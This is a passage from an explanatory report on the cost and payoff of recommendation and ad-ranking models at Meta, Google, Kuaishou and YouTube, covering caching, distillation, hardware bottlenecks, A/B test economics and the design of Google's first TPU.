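| 1 minute | 51.6% | −0.001% |
| 5 minutes | 68.7% | +0.003% |
| 10 minutes | not given | +0.06% |
| 1 hour | 89.7% | not given |
| 6 hours | 97.1% | not given |

Prediction error was essentially flat with cache time limits of up to five minutes and began to rise at ten. With limits of one or five minutes, five of Meta's models used 43% to 64% less computing, measured by the power they drew. This is good evidence that the cache saves computing. The evidence on advertising results is less direct because the paper reports prediction error but not revenue.

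Meta also keeps a second store of results up to one or two hours old for when the user model fails, because an older user representation is worse than a fresh one but much better than none. In one early-stage model, this store cut the share of requests without a user representation from 6.5% to 0.1%.

Zhou and colleagues describe a conflict among complex models, fresh results and tight deadlines, where a platform can fully have only two of the three. Models keep growing and deadlines stay the same, so Meta looks for savings by accepting less fresh results.

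Newer systems refresh a stored result when the user acts, as well as when it gets too old. When YouTube's system receives a scoring request, it first looks for a stored user representation that has not expired. If there is none, it starts computing a new one in the background. *TokenMinds* (2026) notes that the computing needed for the live request therefore does not depend on the size of the model that produces the representation. The system in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* refreshes its stored result after every ad click, because refreshing after every event would take much more computing.

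Kuaishou went further in September 2026 and stored the recommended ads themselves. A large model chose candidate ads in the background after recent user activity, and live requests read the stored candidates. Advertisers' spending rose 5.2% in a seven-day A/B test in local-services advertising, with 5% of traffic in each group, according to *OneLatent* (2026). The test compared the new system with the previous production system, which was smaller and ran live, so it cannot show how much Kuaishou lost by not running the large model live.

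Stored representations also go out of date when the model changes. The usual remedy is to recompute the whole table at intervals. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a cache that is trained alongside the model, which keeps the stored values current. In live tests, an early prototype improved reshares and time spent compared with bulk recomputation. The paper does not report the size of these gains, so it is unclear whether they justified the extra engineering.

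### Hand-written rules

A rule can replace the model altogether. For example, an app store can rank apps by number of installs, which takes almost no computing. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if a model would double a product's results, a simple rule will get halfway there. He recommends launching with a rule when data is scarce and moving to a model once the rule gets complicated, because a complicated rule is "unmaintainable".

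Rules handle exceptions poorly. Early Google Search matched only words, and Google's *How AI powers great search results* gives the example of "pziza", which found nothing useful unless a page contained the same misspelling. Engineers can add rules for spelling, synonyms and word order, but each new rule can interfere with earlier ones. Rules help least with rare queries, because engineers don't write a rule for a query that appears only once.

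Google's traditional search ranking resembled BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and gives more weight to unusual ones, according to records published by the U.S. Department of Justice. One of these records, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), shows that engineers still hand-crafted almost every ranking signal except RankBrain and DeepRank. They study the data, choose a mathematical curve and set a threshold. Such rules take little computing, and an engineer can also see why a signal went wrong and adjust it, which is much harder with a neural network.

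Another important signal, Navboost, is a table of past clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, describing it as "just a giant table" that records how many clicks each page received for each query. Looking up a common query takes little compute and draws on many past clicks, but the table has no data for a new query.

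Rules and tables also need upkeep. Zinkevich reports that the Google Play app store team once left a table unrefreshed for six months, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He recommends feeding a good rule's output into the model as an input, so that a platform moving to machine learning keeps its engineers' knowledge.

### Small models that copy large ones

In distillation, engineers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the scores that a large model, the teacher, gave to many examples offline. The platform then runs only the student on live requests. The student learns more from each example than it would from clicks alone, because click logs show only whether someone clicked, while the teacher can estimate that one ignored ad had a 3% chance of a click and another had 0.1%.

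A student model saves the most when there are many candidates to score. Suppose a teacher needs 1 billion operations per candidate and a student needs 0.05 billion. Scoring 10,000 candidates for each of 10 billion daily requests would cost about $463,000 a day with the teacher and $23,000 with the student, assuming the example chips are always busy. Having the teacher score 10 billion sampled candidates a day to train the student would add about $46. If the student scored only the final 100 candidates per request, it would save less than $4,500 a day, and even a tiny loss of accuracy could cost the platform more than that.

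A student model is usually less accurate than its teacher. It copies the teacher's mistakes, has less capacity for unusual cases, and needs retraining as ads and users' tastes change. A two-tower student also cannot reproduce predictions that depend on processing the user and the ad together.

A small model can gain a lot from agreeing better with the larger models that come after it, which never see the ads it drops. *CS3* (2026) describes changes to a two-tower retrieval model on an advertising platform with over 400 million daily users. In live tests, revenue rose 8.4% in one part of the platform and 1.4% and 2.2% in two others, while the number of requests the system could handle fell by less than 0.6%. Most of the 8.4% gain came from the component that made the retrieval model more consistent with the later rankers. The spread between 1.4% and 8.4% suggests that the gain depends heavily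 on how good the old model was.

### RankBrain, DeepRank and BERT in Google Search

Google's search ranking combines most of these methods, and cost limits where it uses its deep models. RankBrain, introduced in 2015, scores how relevant a page is to a query. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the model treats text as a collection of separate words, so "dog bites man" looks much like "man bites dog". Even so, Google ran it on only the final 20 or 30 results, partly because of its cost.

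BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, reads each word in the context of the words around it. Google used it to build DeepRank, which Nayak called the largest single improvement to search since RankBrain. For the test query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", the older system returned general pages about filling prescriptions, while DeepRank found a page about whether a friend or relative could collect a prescription.

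Reading words in context takes much more arithmetic. If a BERT-style model needs 20 billion operations to score one page, 30 pages would take 600 billion, which the example chip could finish in 10 milliseconds for 0.0003 cents. An ordinary processor that sustains 1 trillion operations a second would need 600 milliseconds, so Google would have to spread the pages over many machines to answer in time. Scoring 1,000 pages would take even the example chip a third of a second but cost under 0.01 cents, so at this size the deadline is likely to be a tighter limit than the money.

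Google described the same problem in *Understanding searches better than ever before*, its 2019 announcement of BERT in Search. It said that some BERT models "push the limits" of traditional hardware and that it was using its TPUs to serve search results for the first time. Google expected BERT to help it understand about one in ten US searches in English. BERT may have processed more searches than that, since a model can run on a query without improving the results.

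The announcement is good evidence that Google chose TPUs for this job, but it gives no cost or response time for either kind of chip, and it does not show that serving BERT on other hardware was impossible. Nayak testified at the trial that Google's investment in TPUs was a key element that "allowed us to develop BERT at all". He was talking about research and development, so his testimony does not show how much the chips saved in daily use.

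Nayak said that Google's teams consider capacity and latency as well as quality when they decide whether to launch a change, and added, "We don't think in terms of cost per se." When a government lawyer suggested that money limits the capacity, he replied that he was sure there was some constraint of that sort. A cheaper chip relaxes that constraint, because the same budget buys more capacity and a team can score more pages or use a larger model.

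Google would have had reason to keep its hand-written signals even if running BERT on every page had cost nothing. According to a 2019 Google presentation shown in court, the company was not turning ranking entirely over to deep learning because the models were still a "black box". Nayak agreed that handing over the whole system would be risky and make it very hard to control.

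## Where the computing goes in production data centres

In 2019, recommendation models took about 79% of the processor cycles that Facebook used for AI inference in a production data centre, according to Gupta and colleagues. (The paper gives the figure as "up to 79%" in one place and "over 79%" in another.) Image recognition, language processing and other AI uses took the rest. A cycle is one tick of a processor's clock. Processors use cycles while waiting for data as well as while calculating, so this share measures processor time rather than the amount of arithmetic.

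*Hercules* (Ke, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a paper on scheduling recommendation models, reports that Facebook was running a few hundred of them at the time. Three classes of model used 65% of all AI inference cycles: small models that filter candidates, rankers with many embedding tables, and rankers with large matrix layers.

The 79% figure excludes training and all the ordinary software behind a website. It also comes from one company, whose products are mostly feeds and ads, at a time when that company ran this work on Intel CPUs. *Hercules* cites earlier work for its figure of roughly 80%, so that figure is not a second measurement.

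Newer statements from Meta are vaguer. Coburn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recommendation models "currently represent the majority of inference workloads at Meta", but gave no percentage. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (March 2026) called ranking and recommendation "the dominant Meta workload before GenAI took off", which suggests that their share is falling. The two chips that Meta plans to deploy in 2027 are both designed first for generative AI. In July, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "a substantial amount of the compute" goes to training models, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). He did not say how the rest is divided among feeds, ads and chatbots.

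A new percentage would also be harder to interpret than the old one. Meta now runs a language model over every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram and passes the results to its ranking systems. That work could count as either generative AI or recommendation, and the choice might change the percentage considerably.

### Google's workload on TPUs

Google has published the mix of workloads it runs on more than one generation of TPU. The figures below come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

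| Year | TPUs counted | Recommendation models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First generation, for inference only | 61% | 0% (not yet invented) |
| 2022 | Fourth generation, from the training line | about 25% | 60% |
| 2026 | TPUs for training, internal work only | not given | 74% |

The recommendation models of 2016 combined simple stacks of matrix layers with embedding tables. They served advertising, search ranking, YouTube and the Google Play app store.

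The rows of the table count different chips doing different jobs, so the fall in recommendation's share from 61% to 25%, and then to something smaller, does not necessarily mean that recommendation declined. The 2016 row covers a chip that could only run trained models. The 2026 row covers the chips that Google uses for training, and so presumably leaves out Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, which focuses on inference. A model that answers billions of requests a day may take up a large share of inference computing but a small share of training computing.

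Use can also grow while the share falls. If Google's TPU computing tripled between 2016 and 2022, a 25% share in 2022 would be more computing than a 61% share in 2016. Google Search also uses BERT, a Transformer, to score pages for ranking, so some of the 74% may well be search.

The Facebook figure can't be treated as part of the same trend either, because it counts CPU cycles at another company. The two sets of figures show only that recommendation was the largest use of AI inference at Facebook in 2019 and on Google's first TPU in 2016, and that by 2022 Transformers had overtaken it on Google's main training chip.

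### Why moving data can take longer than arithmetic

To find where the cycles went, Gupta and colleagues built synthetic models that imitate the three classes and timed them on an Intel Broadwell server, scoring one candidate at a time. The last column below, calculated from their timings, gives the overall speed-up if a new chip did the matrix multiplication ten times faster and everything else at the old speed.

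| Class of model | Time per candidate | Share of time on matrix multiplication | Share on table lookups | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small filter | 0.04 ms | 61% | 20% | 2.2 times |
| Ranker with many tables | 0.30 ms | at most 20% | 80% | at most 1.2 times |
| Ranker with large matrix layers | 0.60 ms | over 96% | under 4% | over 7 times |

A chip built for matrix multiplication would suit a ranker with large matrix layers very well and one with many lookup tables poorly. Across the fleet, table lookups alone took nearly 15% of all AI inference cycles, or about 19% of the cycles used for recommendation. That was four times as much as all convolutional networks took, the usual kind of network for images.

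Lookups are slow because the processor often has to fetch rows from main memory, which is much slower than the small cache where it keeps recently used data. The lookup step missed the cache about 8 times per thousand instructions, compared with 0.2 for a matrix layer. Earlier work cited by Gupta and colleagues found that most misses came from rows the processor had not touched before, and a bigger cache does not help with those. Much larger caches may still help, because MTIA 2i later served around half of its lookups from 256 MB of memory on the chip.

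Each prediction takes longer when several copies of a model share a server, because the copies compete for the same cache and the same path to memory. When the researchers ran eight copies on one machine, the time per prediction rose by a factor of 2.6 for the ranker with many tables, 1.6 for the ranker with large matrix layers and 1.3 for the filter. Sharing still raises the total number of predictions per server.

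Faster access to memory can speed up lookups even when the chips stay the same. *DisaggRec* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied a server with two processors, each with its own bank of memory. Half of the lookups went to the other processor's bank, over a link that carries about 55 GB a second, compared with 145 for a processor's own bank. When the team rearranged the tables so that each processor read only its own bank, lookup time fell by more than 60%.

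Part of the gain came from adding rows together before sending them. If a model needs 100 rows of 64 two-byte numbers, sending all the rows takes 12,800 bytes, while sending only their sum takes 128 bytes.

### Why CPUs ran these models poorly

Memory is not the whole explanation. Hsia, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Stack Workload Characterization of Deep Recommendation Systems*, ran eight recommendation models, patterned on ones from Facebook, Google, Alibaba and others, on two Intel CPUs and two Nvidia GPUs. On the older CPU, the cause of the delay depended on the model:

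- Models with large matrix layers ran short of arithmetic units.
- Models with many lookups lost time in the decoder, the part of the processor that turns a program's instructions into steps it can carry out.
- Models that weigh a person's past actions often had to wait for the program's own instructions, which did not fit in the fastest cache.

The newer CPU, which had wider arithmetic units and predicted upcoming instructions more accurately, ran all eight models faster. Memory then became the main bottleneck, so no single improvement to the CPU would have removed the bottlenecks in all eight models.

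GPUs sped up some models much more than others. On models made mostly of matrix layers, they were about ten times as fast as the older CPU with batches of around a thousand, and two to four times as fast with batches under a hundred. On the two models with the heaviest lookups, they were less than four times as fast at any batch size. With small batches, the newer CPU ran those two models at least twice as fast as one of the GPUs. The GPUs spent much of their time copying inputs from the CPU.

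These were laboratory machines running untrained public models on a single thread, so the speed-ups do not carry over to a production fleet. The GPUs had 11 and 16 GB of memory, while the ranking models that Meta described in 2025 take 100 to 300 GB. The finding that the bottleneck differs between models is more reliable than the speed-up figures, because Facebook's own timings also showed it.

Later evidence points the same way, though much of it is about training. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) reports that TPUs sped up the matrix arithmetic in Google's ads models but that other bottlenecks persist. This is despite TPUs having included small separate cores for embedding tables since the second generation. Meta (2026) says that embedding tables can hold over 99% of a recommendation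 model's parameters, so it has to split the model across many chips that constantly exchange data. On GPUs, that traffic uses the same circuits as the arithmetic and can slow the arithmetic by over 20%. Meta was introducing a chip it had designed to avoid this, so it had a reason to choose a case that made GPUs look bad.

Where the computing goes in inference now depends on the stage, from retrieval to late-stage ranking. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a Meta paper on writing low-level code for its different chips, notes that retrieval needs high throughput on very large batches, while late-stage ranking needs heavy arithmetic in under 100 milliseconds. Faster matrix multiplication therefore probably helps late-stage ranking more than early-stage ranking, where memory bandwidth is the tighter limit.

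### Idle and over-provisioned capacity

A fleet also contains a lot of idle hardware. *Hercules* plots the traffic of two recommendation services in four data centres over a week in March 2021. Both services and all four data centres peaked at about the same time of day, so neither service could borrow much capacity from the other at peak hours. The combined load differed by more than 50% between peak and off-peak hours.

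If the load moved steadily between half its peak and its peak, it would average 75% of the peak, and each query would cost a third more than on machines that were always busy. The 40% utilisation assumed in the funnel example raises the cost per query much more.

Some of the idle time occurs inside the server. When Ke and colleagues split one model's work among two to four CPU cores, the cores sat idle 25% to 74% of the time, because the final layers cannot start until the lookups and earlier layers have finished. They also found that CPU utilisation was a bad guide to how many predictions a server could deliver, so a fleet that looks busy may still be able to deliver more.

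*Hercules* proposes better scheduling as a remedy. A fleet holds several generations of server, and each model runs best on some of them. A greedy scheduler gives each model the fastest free server, which can use up servers that would benefit another model more. *Hercules* measures every pairing of model and server in advance, then chooses the most efficient assignment for the whole fleet. It needed up to 47.7% less capacity and up to 23.7% less power than the greedy scheduler. A platform that already schedules well would save less, but the result shows that software can free capacity on a scale comparable to the 44% cost saving Meta reports for MTIA 2i.

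Platforms also waste money when servers combine memory and GPUs in fixed proportions. One of the servers in *DisaggRec* has 2 TB of main memory and eight GPUs. A model with 7.8 TB of tables would fill four of these servers and tie up their 32 GPUs, even if its arithmetic needed only five. Ke and colleagues estimated that idle parts account for up to 23.1% of total cost of ownership, and spare servers for failures up to another 6.8%. They proposed separate machines for memory and computing, so that a platform could buy as much of each as it needs, and estimated a saving of up to 49.3%. These figures are best cases for their own design.

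They also projected that the total cost of serving on ordinary servers could grow up to 12.4 times in three years. In that projection, one model's tables grow from 1.4 TB to 7.8 TB, and another model's arithmetic grows 18.9 times. The projected table size looks too high so far, since the largest model in Meta's 2025 list takes 2 TB, though the list covers only some of its models. The projected growth in arithmetic looks more plausible, since one of Meta's main ad models grew almost sevenfold in the eight months it took to move it to MTIA 2i.

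### What a share of cycles leaves out

A workload's share of cycles is a poor guide to its share of spending. A count of busy cycles would understate spending on the model that ties up 32 GPUs while using five of them. It would overstate spending on work that runs on cheaper chips. If recommendation makes up half of a platform's work, and the platform moves all of it from GPUs to chips that do the same work for 44% less, recommendation is still half of the work but only 36% of the spending.

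Cycles are an even worse guide to what the predictions are worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta took $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising. Recommendation models choose those ads, as well as the unpaid posts and videos that keep people in the apps long enough to see them. Only a live A/B test would show how much Meta would lose by running cheaper models, because a filter that takes 2% of the cycles may be almost irreplaceable, while a ranker that takes 20% may be only slightly better than one half its size.

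## What larger ranking models earn in live tests

A platform can measure what a better model is worth by running a live A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to a treatment group that gets the new model and others to a control group that keeps the old one. The system usually applies a fixed formula to each user's ID, so the same person stays in the same group throughout. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, so if revenue differs by more than chance could explain, the model is the likely cause.

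*Decoupled Temporal Encoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a typical test in an ad system in the Taobao app. Engineers gave a new ranking model to 20% of users, kept the old one for another 20%, and ran the test for three full weeks so that every day of the week counted equally. With the new model, the click rate was 1.8% higher and revenue per thousand showings was 3.0% higher, while the average response time was 15.5 milliseconds, up from 15.4 with the old one.

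Smaller gains need far more users, because people differ so much from one another. A common rule of thumb is:

users per group = 16 × (spread ÷ smallest gain to detect)²

The spread is the standard deviation across users divided by the average. If time spent in an app has a spread of 1, detecting a 0.1% gain takes 16 million users in each group. Ad revenue varies more between users because most people click no ads on most days. With a spread of 5, detecting the same percentage gain would take 400 million users per group, though platforms can reduce the number by adjusting for each user's earlier behaviour.

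These estimates roughly fit what Kuaishou does. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes tests on 5% of traffic, or about 20 million of the app's 400 million daily users, and treats a 0.1% change in time spent as significant.

### What a 0.1% gain is worth

Meta's advertising revenue was running at about $238 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. A model that raised that revenue by 0.1% would bring in another $238 million a year. If an accelerator costs $40,000 to own over four years, as in the chip-design example, four years of that gain would pay for almost 24,000 accelerators, nearly as many as the whole funnel needed in the example with 10 billion requests a day.

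That calculation uses revenue, but many test reports give conversions, which tend to rise by a larger percentage than revenue does. Xiong and colleagues reported that Meta's long-history user model raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%, and they put the business impact at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If revenue had also risen by 4.3%, the gain would have been about $10 billion across all of Meta's advertising, or $5 billion if Feed and Reels brought in half of that revenue. A gain of $500 million would be only 0.2% of Meta's ad revenue.

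One likely reason for the gap is that many advertisers have fixed budgets. A better model gets them more sales for the same money, and Meta earns more only if they then raise their budgets or bids.

### Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model

In late 2025 Meta launched the Adaptive Ranking Model, a much larger ad-ranking model, on Instagram. In March 2026 Meta compared its complexity to that of leading language models, which use roughly 10 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's late-stage rankers in the 2025 table used at most 2 billion operations per candidate. The new model still has to respond in about 100 milliseconds. Meta says that simply adding hardware would be "economically unsustainable", so it used several methods to hold down the cost.

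The first is to process the user once per request instead of once per ad. An ordinary ranker mixes information about the user and the ad in its first layers, so it has to repeat almost everything for each ad. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ROCS*, explain the alternative, in which information can pass from the user's side of the model to the ad's side but never back. The user's side then gives the same output for every ad, and the system can reuse it:

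operations per candidate = ad's side + (user's side ÷ number of candidates)

Unlike a two-tower model, this design lets the ad's side draw on the user's information at every layer.

On a public video dataset, Chen and colleagues started with a model that took 1.10 million operations per candidate. The rebuilt version took 0.83 million once for the user's side and 0.26 million for each candidate, or about 0.27 million per candidate when scoring 100. That cut the arithmetic by 75% but made the ranking slightly less accurate. They then enlarged both sides until the total was back at 1.10 million, and the model became slightly more accurate than the original. A platform can therefore use the saving to cut costs or to improve predictions.

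The team also stopped the GPU from copying the user's data for every candidate, which cut one step from 0.55 to 0.23 milliseconds. The table below compares throughput on recorded traffic with the savings Chen and colleagues reported from live use. The middle column is the share of chips that would become unnecessary, calculated from the throughput gain.

| Type of model | Throughput gain on recorded traffic | Chips this would save | Capacity saved in live use | Change in main business measure |
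|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-video ranking | 47% | 32% | 32% | +0.04% |
| Ads ranking | 62% | 38% | 38% | none |
| Ads retrieval | 196% | 66% | 29% | +0.2% |

The two ranking rows match exactly, so Meta may have calculated the live savings from the recorded-traffic tests. In retrieval, Meta may have used part of the saving to run a larger model, which would also explain the higher business gain. These savings are a little smaller than the 44% Meta reports for its MTIA chip, but they came from changing the model and its software. The code relies on features of recent Nvidia GPUs, so engineers would have to adapt it for other chips.

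Meta also now picks a model of suitable size for each request, based on the person's context and intent. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one and handles one request in ten, the total cost is 1.9 times that of using the small model for every request. Using the large model for every request would cost ten times as much. This approach works well if a few requests account for much of the possible gain, but Meta has not published the rule it uses to pick them.

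Another saving comes from 8-bit arithmetic. Numbers stored in 8 bits take half the memory of 16-bit numbers, and chips can multiply them faster, but the rounding can make predictions less accurate. Meta tested the layers and used 8 bits only in those where rounding did little harm. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for a Meta video model, with 8 bits for the largest matrix multiplications, 16 bits for most other steps and 4 bits for moving embeddings between machines. Serving throughput rose 40% with no loss of accuracy.

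Meta's engineers also merged thousands of small operations into larger ones and moved input preparation from CPUs to GPUs, which had often been idle for lack of data. The model now uses 35% of its chips' peak arithmetic capacity, close to the one-third assumed in the funnel example and about three times the 11.2% that Kuaishou reported for its older ranking model.

The last problem was memory, because the model can hold around a trillion parameters, mostly in embedding tables that no longer fit on one GPU. Meta split the tables across several GPUs, removed unused rows and let some features share a table. Meta says the split version runs as fast as a model on a single GPU.

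According to Meta, the model raised conversions by 3% and click rates by 5% "for targeted users". Meta did not publish the added cost, the size of the targeted group, or how it measured the gain. If those users produced 10% of Instagram's conversions, the total would rise by 0.3%, and if they produced half, by 1.5%. Meta describes the return as high, which is plausible given what small gains are worth to it. But without the added cost and the group's size, outsiders cannot check whether the added margin exceeds the added cost.

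### Results from video feeds

Video platforms publish more detail. Ding and colleagues replaced HSTU, Meta's earlier sequence model, with a successor, ULTRA-HSTU, on a video service that reaches billions of people a day. In 30-day tests, a measure of viewing rose 4.11%, and engagement measures such as likes and shares rose by 2.3% to 8.2%. Two company-wide measures, of the kind that count visits or daily users, rose 0.217% and 0.037%. Meta considers gains of 0.05% in the first and 0.01% in the second highly significant. Both rose much less than viewing did, probably because people who watch more videos per visit do not necessarily visit more often.

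The offline results show how much of this depends on design:

| Model | Past events read | Layers | Operations per example | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU | 3,072 | 6 | 0.118 trillion | baseline |
| HSTU | 16,384 | 10 | 4.692 trillion | −0.44% |
| ULTRA-HSTU | 16,384 | 18 | 0.436 trillion | −0.78% |

The old design needed 40 times as much arithmetic to cut its error by 0.44%, while the new design cut its error by 0.78% with less than four times as much. The new design stores each video and the person's reaction to it as one item instead of two, and compares each item with only some of the others. Its later layers process only the most recent part of the history. The live test combined a better design with a larger model, so we can't tell from it what the extra computing would have earned alone.

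Kuaishou's OneRec needs ten times the arithmetic of the ranking model it replaced, but the *OneRec Technical Report* puts its operating cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's. The old system used more than half of its serving resources to store data and move it between machines, and OneRec avoids much of that work by replacing the separate stages with one model. It runs on Nvidia L20 GPUs and uses 28.8% of their peak arithmetic capacity. This redesign on bought GPUs cut costs by far more than the 44% Meta reports for its own chip, though a company with a leaner pipeline would probably save less.

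By itself, OneRec's main model raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by only 0.01%, and likes fell 2%. When Kuaishou added a second model to score OneRec's suggestions and pick the best, the gain in time spent rose to 0.54%. About 0.3 points of that probably came from replacing cached results with fresh ones, judging by a comparison with an uncached control group. Even allowing for this, the scoring step appears to have added far more than the main model did alone.

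*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube test of a model, built on Google's Gemini language models, that suggests videos to the later ranking stages. Adding candidates can improve a feed whichever model supplies them, so in the control, YouTube's best existing retrieval model supplied the same number of extra candidates.

| Change against the enlarged control | Long videos | Shorts |
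|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click rate on the panel | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

This test is stricter than most because it separates the quality of the new suggestions from their number. The new model has about 100 times as many parameters in its neural network as the old one, but it took less than 55% as much arithmetic to train because it needs far fewer examples. He and colleagues do not give the serving cost, which matters more than the training cost to a platform that runs the model for billions of people.

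### What each increase in size adds

Most of these tests changed several things at once. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Kuaishou's ad system, came closest to measuring the value of inference alone. The model writes the ID of an ad piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. At each step it keeps a fixed number of promising partial IDs, and keeping more of them makes it less likely to drop a good ad early.

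Live tests compared four sizes of model, all keeping 512 partial IDs. The smallest, with 30 million parameters, raised ad revenue by 2.13% over the old system, and the largest, with 320 million, raised it by 4.43%. Further tests fixed the size at 160 million parameters and varied the number of partial IDs kept during the search. Keeping 128 raised revenue by 2.33%, and keeping 1,024 raised it by 4.21%.

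On average, each doubling of the model added about 0.7 percentage points of ad revenue, and each doubling of the search added about 0.6. A chip that does the same work for 44% less money can do about 1.8 times as much work on the same budget. If arithmetic grows in line with parameters, that budget could run a model about 1.8 times as large. As a rough estimate, the larger model would add a little under 0.6 points of revenue if it still met the deadline. Kuaishou's figures may not apply to a company whose models are already much larger.

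Kuaishou handles more than 500 requests a second on each L20 with this model, in under 100 milliseconds. Assuming a chip costs $1 an hour and is always busy, a million requests would cost about 56 cents. The system also keeps 60% more partial IDs at quiet times, when the chips would otherwise be idle, so part of the gain costs little more than electricity.

*OneRec* (2025), an earlier Kuaishou paper, also reports that, compared with the existing system, a version with 100 million parameters raised total video watch time by 0.57% and one with a billion raised it by 1.21%. Further training on which videos people prefer increased the larger model's gain to 1.68%.

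Larger models do not always need more hardware. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a single model that replaced three stages of a commercial recommendation system. The model did more arithmetic per request but handled 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware budget, partly because it processed each person's history once instead of three times. Sales per user rose 9.74% in a test that split traffic evenly.

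Very few companies report the return on their computing costs. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) gives a return above 5 for a new model in part of Kuaishou's local-services advertising, based on a 10-day test with 5% of traffic in each group. This return compares revenue with computing costs, so it would be lower if calculated from margin.

### What delay costs

A larger model usually takes longer to run, and Google and Bing have deliberately slowed their own pages to measure how users react to delay. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google delayed results for one group of users but not for a control group. Delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%, averaged over four or six weeks, according to Google's announcement as quoted in the blog post *Google Speed Experiment Reference*.

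People who had a 400-millisecond delay for six weeks still made 0.21% fewer searches over the five weeks after it ended. DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance*, an article in a database trade magazine, adds that the loss at Google grew each week. At Bing, delays of 200 milliseconds or more made users respond later by about twice the added time, so a one-second delay made them respond almost two seconds later.

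If losses are proportional to the delay, a 50-millisecond delay would reduce searches by about 0.1%, based on Google's figure for 100 milliseconds, and revenue by 0.12%, based on Bing's 500-millisecond test. Bing found no significant change in any measure when it tested a 50-millisecond delay, according to results that Schurman of Bing and Brutlag of Google presented together in 2009. A loss of 0.1% may have been too small for that test to detect, and the experiments are 17 years old.

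Newer tests measure the model and its delay together, because the treatment group experiences both. *Query- and Candidate-Aware Long User Sequence Modeling for Sponsored Product Ranking* (2026) describes a ranker for shopping ads that took about 12% longer to respond. Over five weeks, clicks and orders per ad shown rose. These gains account for any harm from the slower response, but the page had time to spare because most of the wait came from fetching other models' outputs. A page already at its response-time limit might have lost users.

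### Why the published gains may be too high

Companies rarely publish papers about models that failed. At the usual 5% threshold, about one useless model in 40 will look like a significant improvement by chance. Published estimates of real gains also tend to be too large, because lucky results are more likely to pass the threshold. Kuaishou's results for four model sizes are better evidence than a single test, because revenue rose with every increase in size, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

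Most of the tests above also lasted only one to five weeks, long enough to measure clicks but too short to show whether people tire of the feed or video makers leave. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new model that increased time spent and used 62% of its GPUs' peak arithmetic speed, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% in Kuaishou's main app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. If new creators stopped posting as a result, the feed could get worse months after the test ended.

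Advertising tests have a further problem because the treatment and control groups share advertisers. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $1,000 a day and the new model finds better customers for it. The advertiser might spend $520 on the treatment group and $480 on the control group, so the test shows a revenue gain of about 8%. When the platform uses the new model for everyone, the advertiser still spends $1,000 and revenue does not change. A platform can avoid this by splitting each advertiser's budget between the groups in advance.

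In the test of shopping ads, orders per showing rose and the cost of a click fell, while total ad spending rose only modestly, which suggests that most of the value of a better model can go to advertisers. In Kuaishou's ad system, the delivery of ads from small and medium-sized advertisers rose 17.5% while revenue rose only about 4%, so part of the change may have been a shift away from larger advertisers. A test can also understate the gain in revenue, because advertisers who get more sales for their money may raise their budgets months after it ends.

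## Google's TPU measured against CPUs and GPUs

Google started designing its own chips in 2013 to lower the cost of inference. Its engineers had discussed GPUs and custom chips since 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost free on spare capacity in the data centres. It began the project after projecting that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force it to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary processors. The company set a target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs and had its first chip, the TPU, in service 15 months after the project began, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017).

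Because the schedule was short, Google built the TPU as a card that fitted into a disk-drive slot in its existing servers and took instructions from the server's CPU. The TPU could only run trained models, so Google kept buying GPUs for training.

### How the first TPU saves money

When a CPU computes a matrix layer, the multiplying and adding take only a small part of the energy. Most of it goes on fetching numbers from memory and deciding what to do next, according to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk by the chief architect of the first TPU. The TPU cuts both costs with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, which works as follows:

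1. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one for each of the 65,536 multipliers, and leaves them there.
2. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one multiplier to the right with each tick of the clock.
3. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to a running sum, and hands the sum to its neighbour.
4. Finished sums leave the grid, and the chip stores them for the next layer.

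The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications. Jouppi says this reuse cuts the overhead energy of each calculation more than tenfold. The design, called a systolic array, dates from the 1970s. At 700 million clock cycles a second, the grid can do 46 trillion multiplications and as many additions every second, for a peak of 92 trillion operations.

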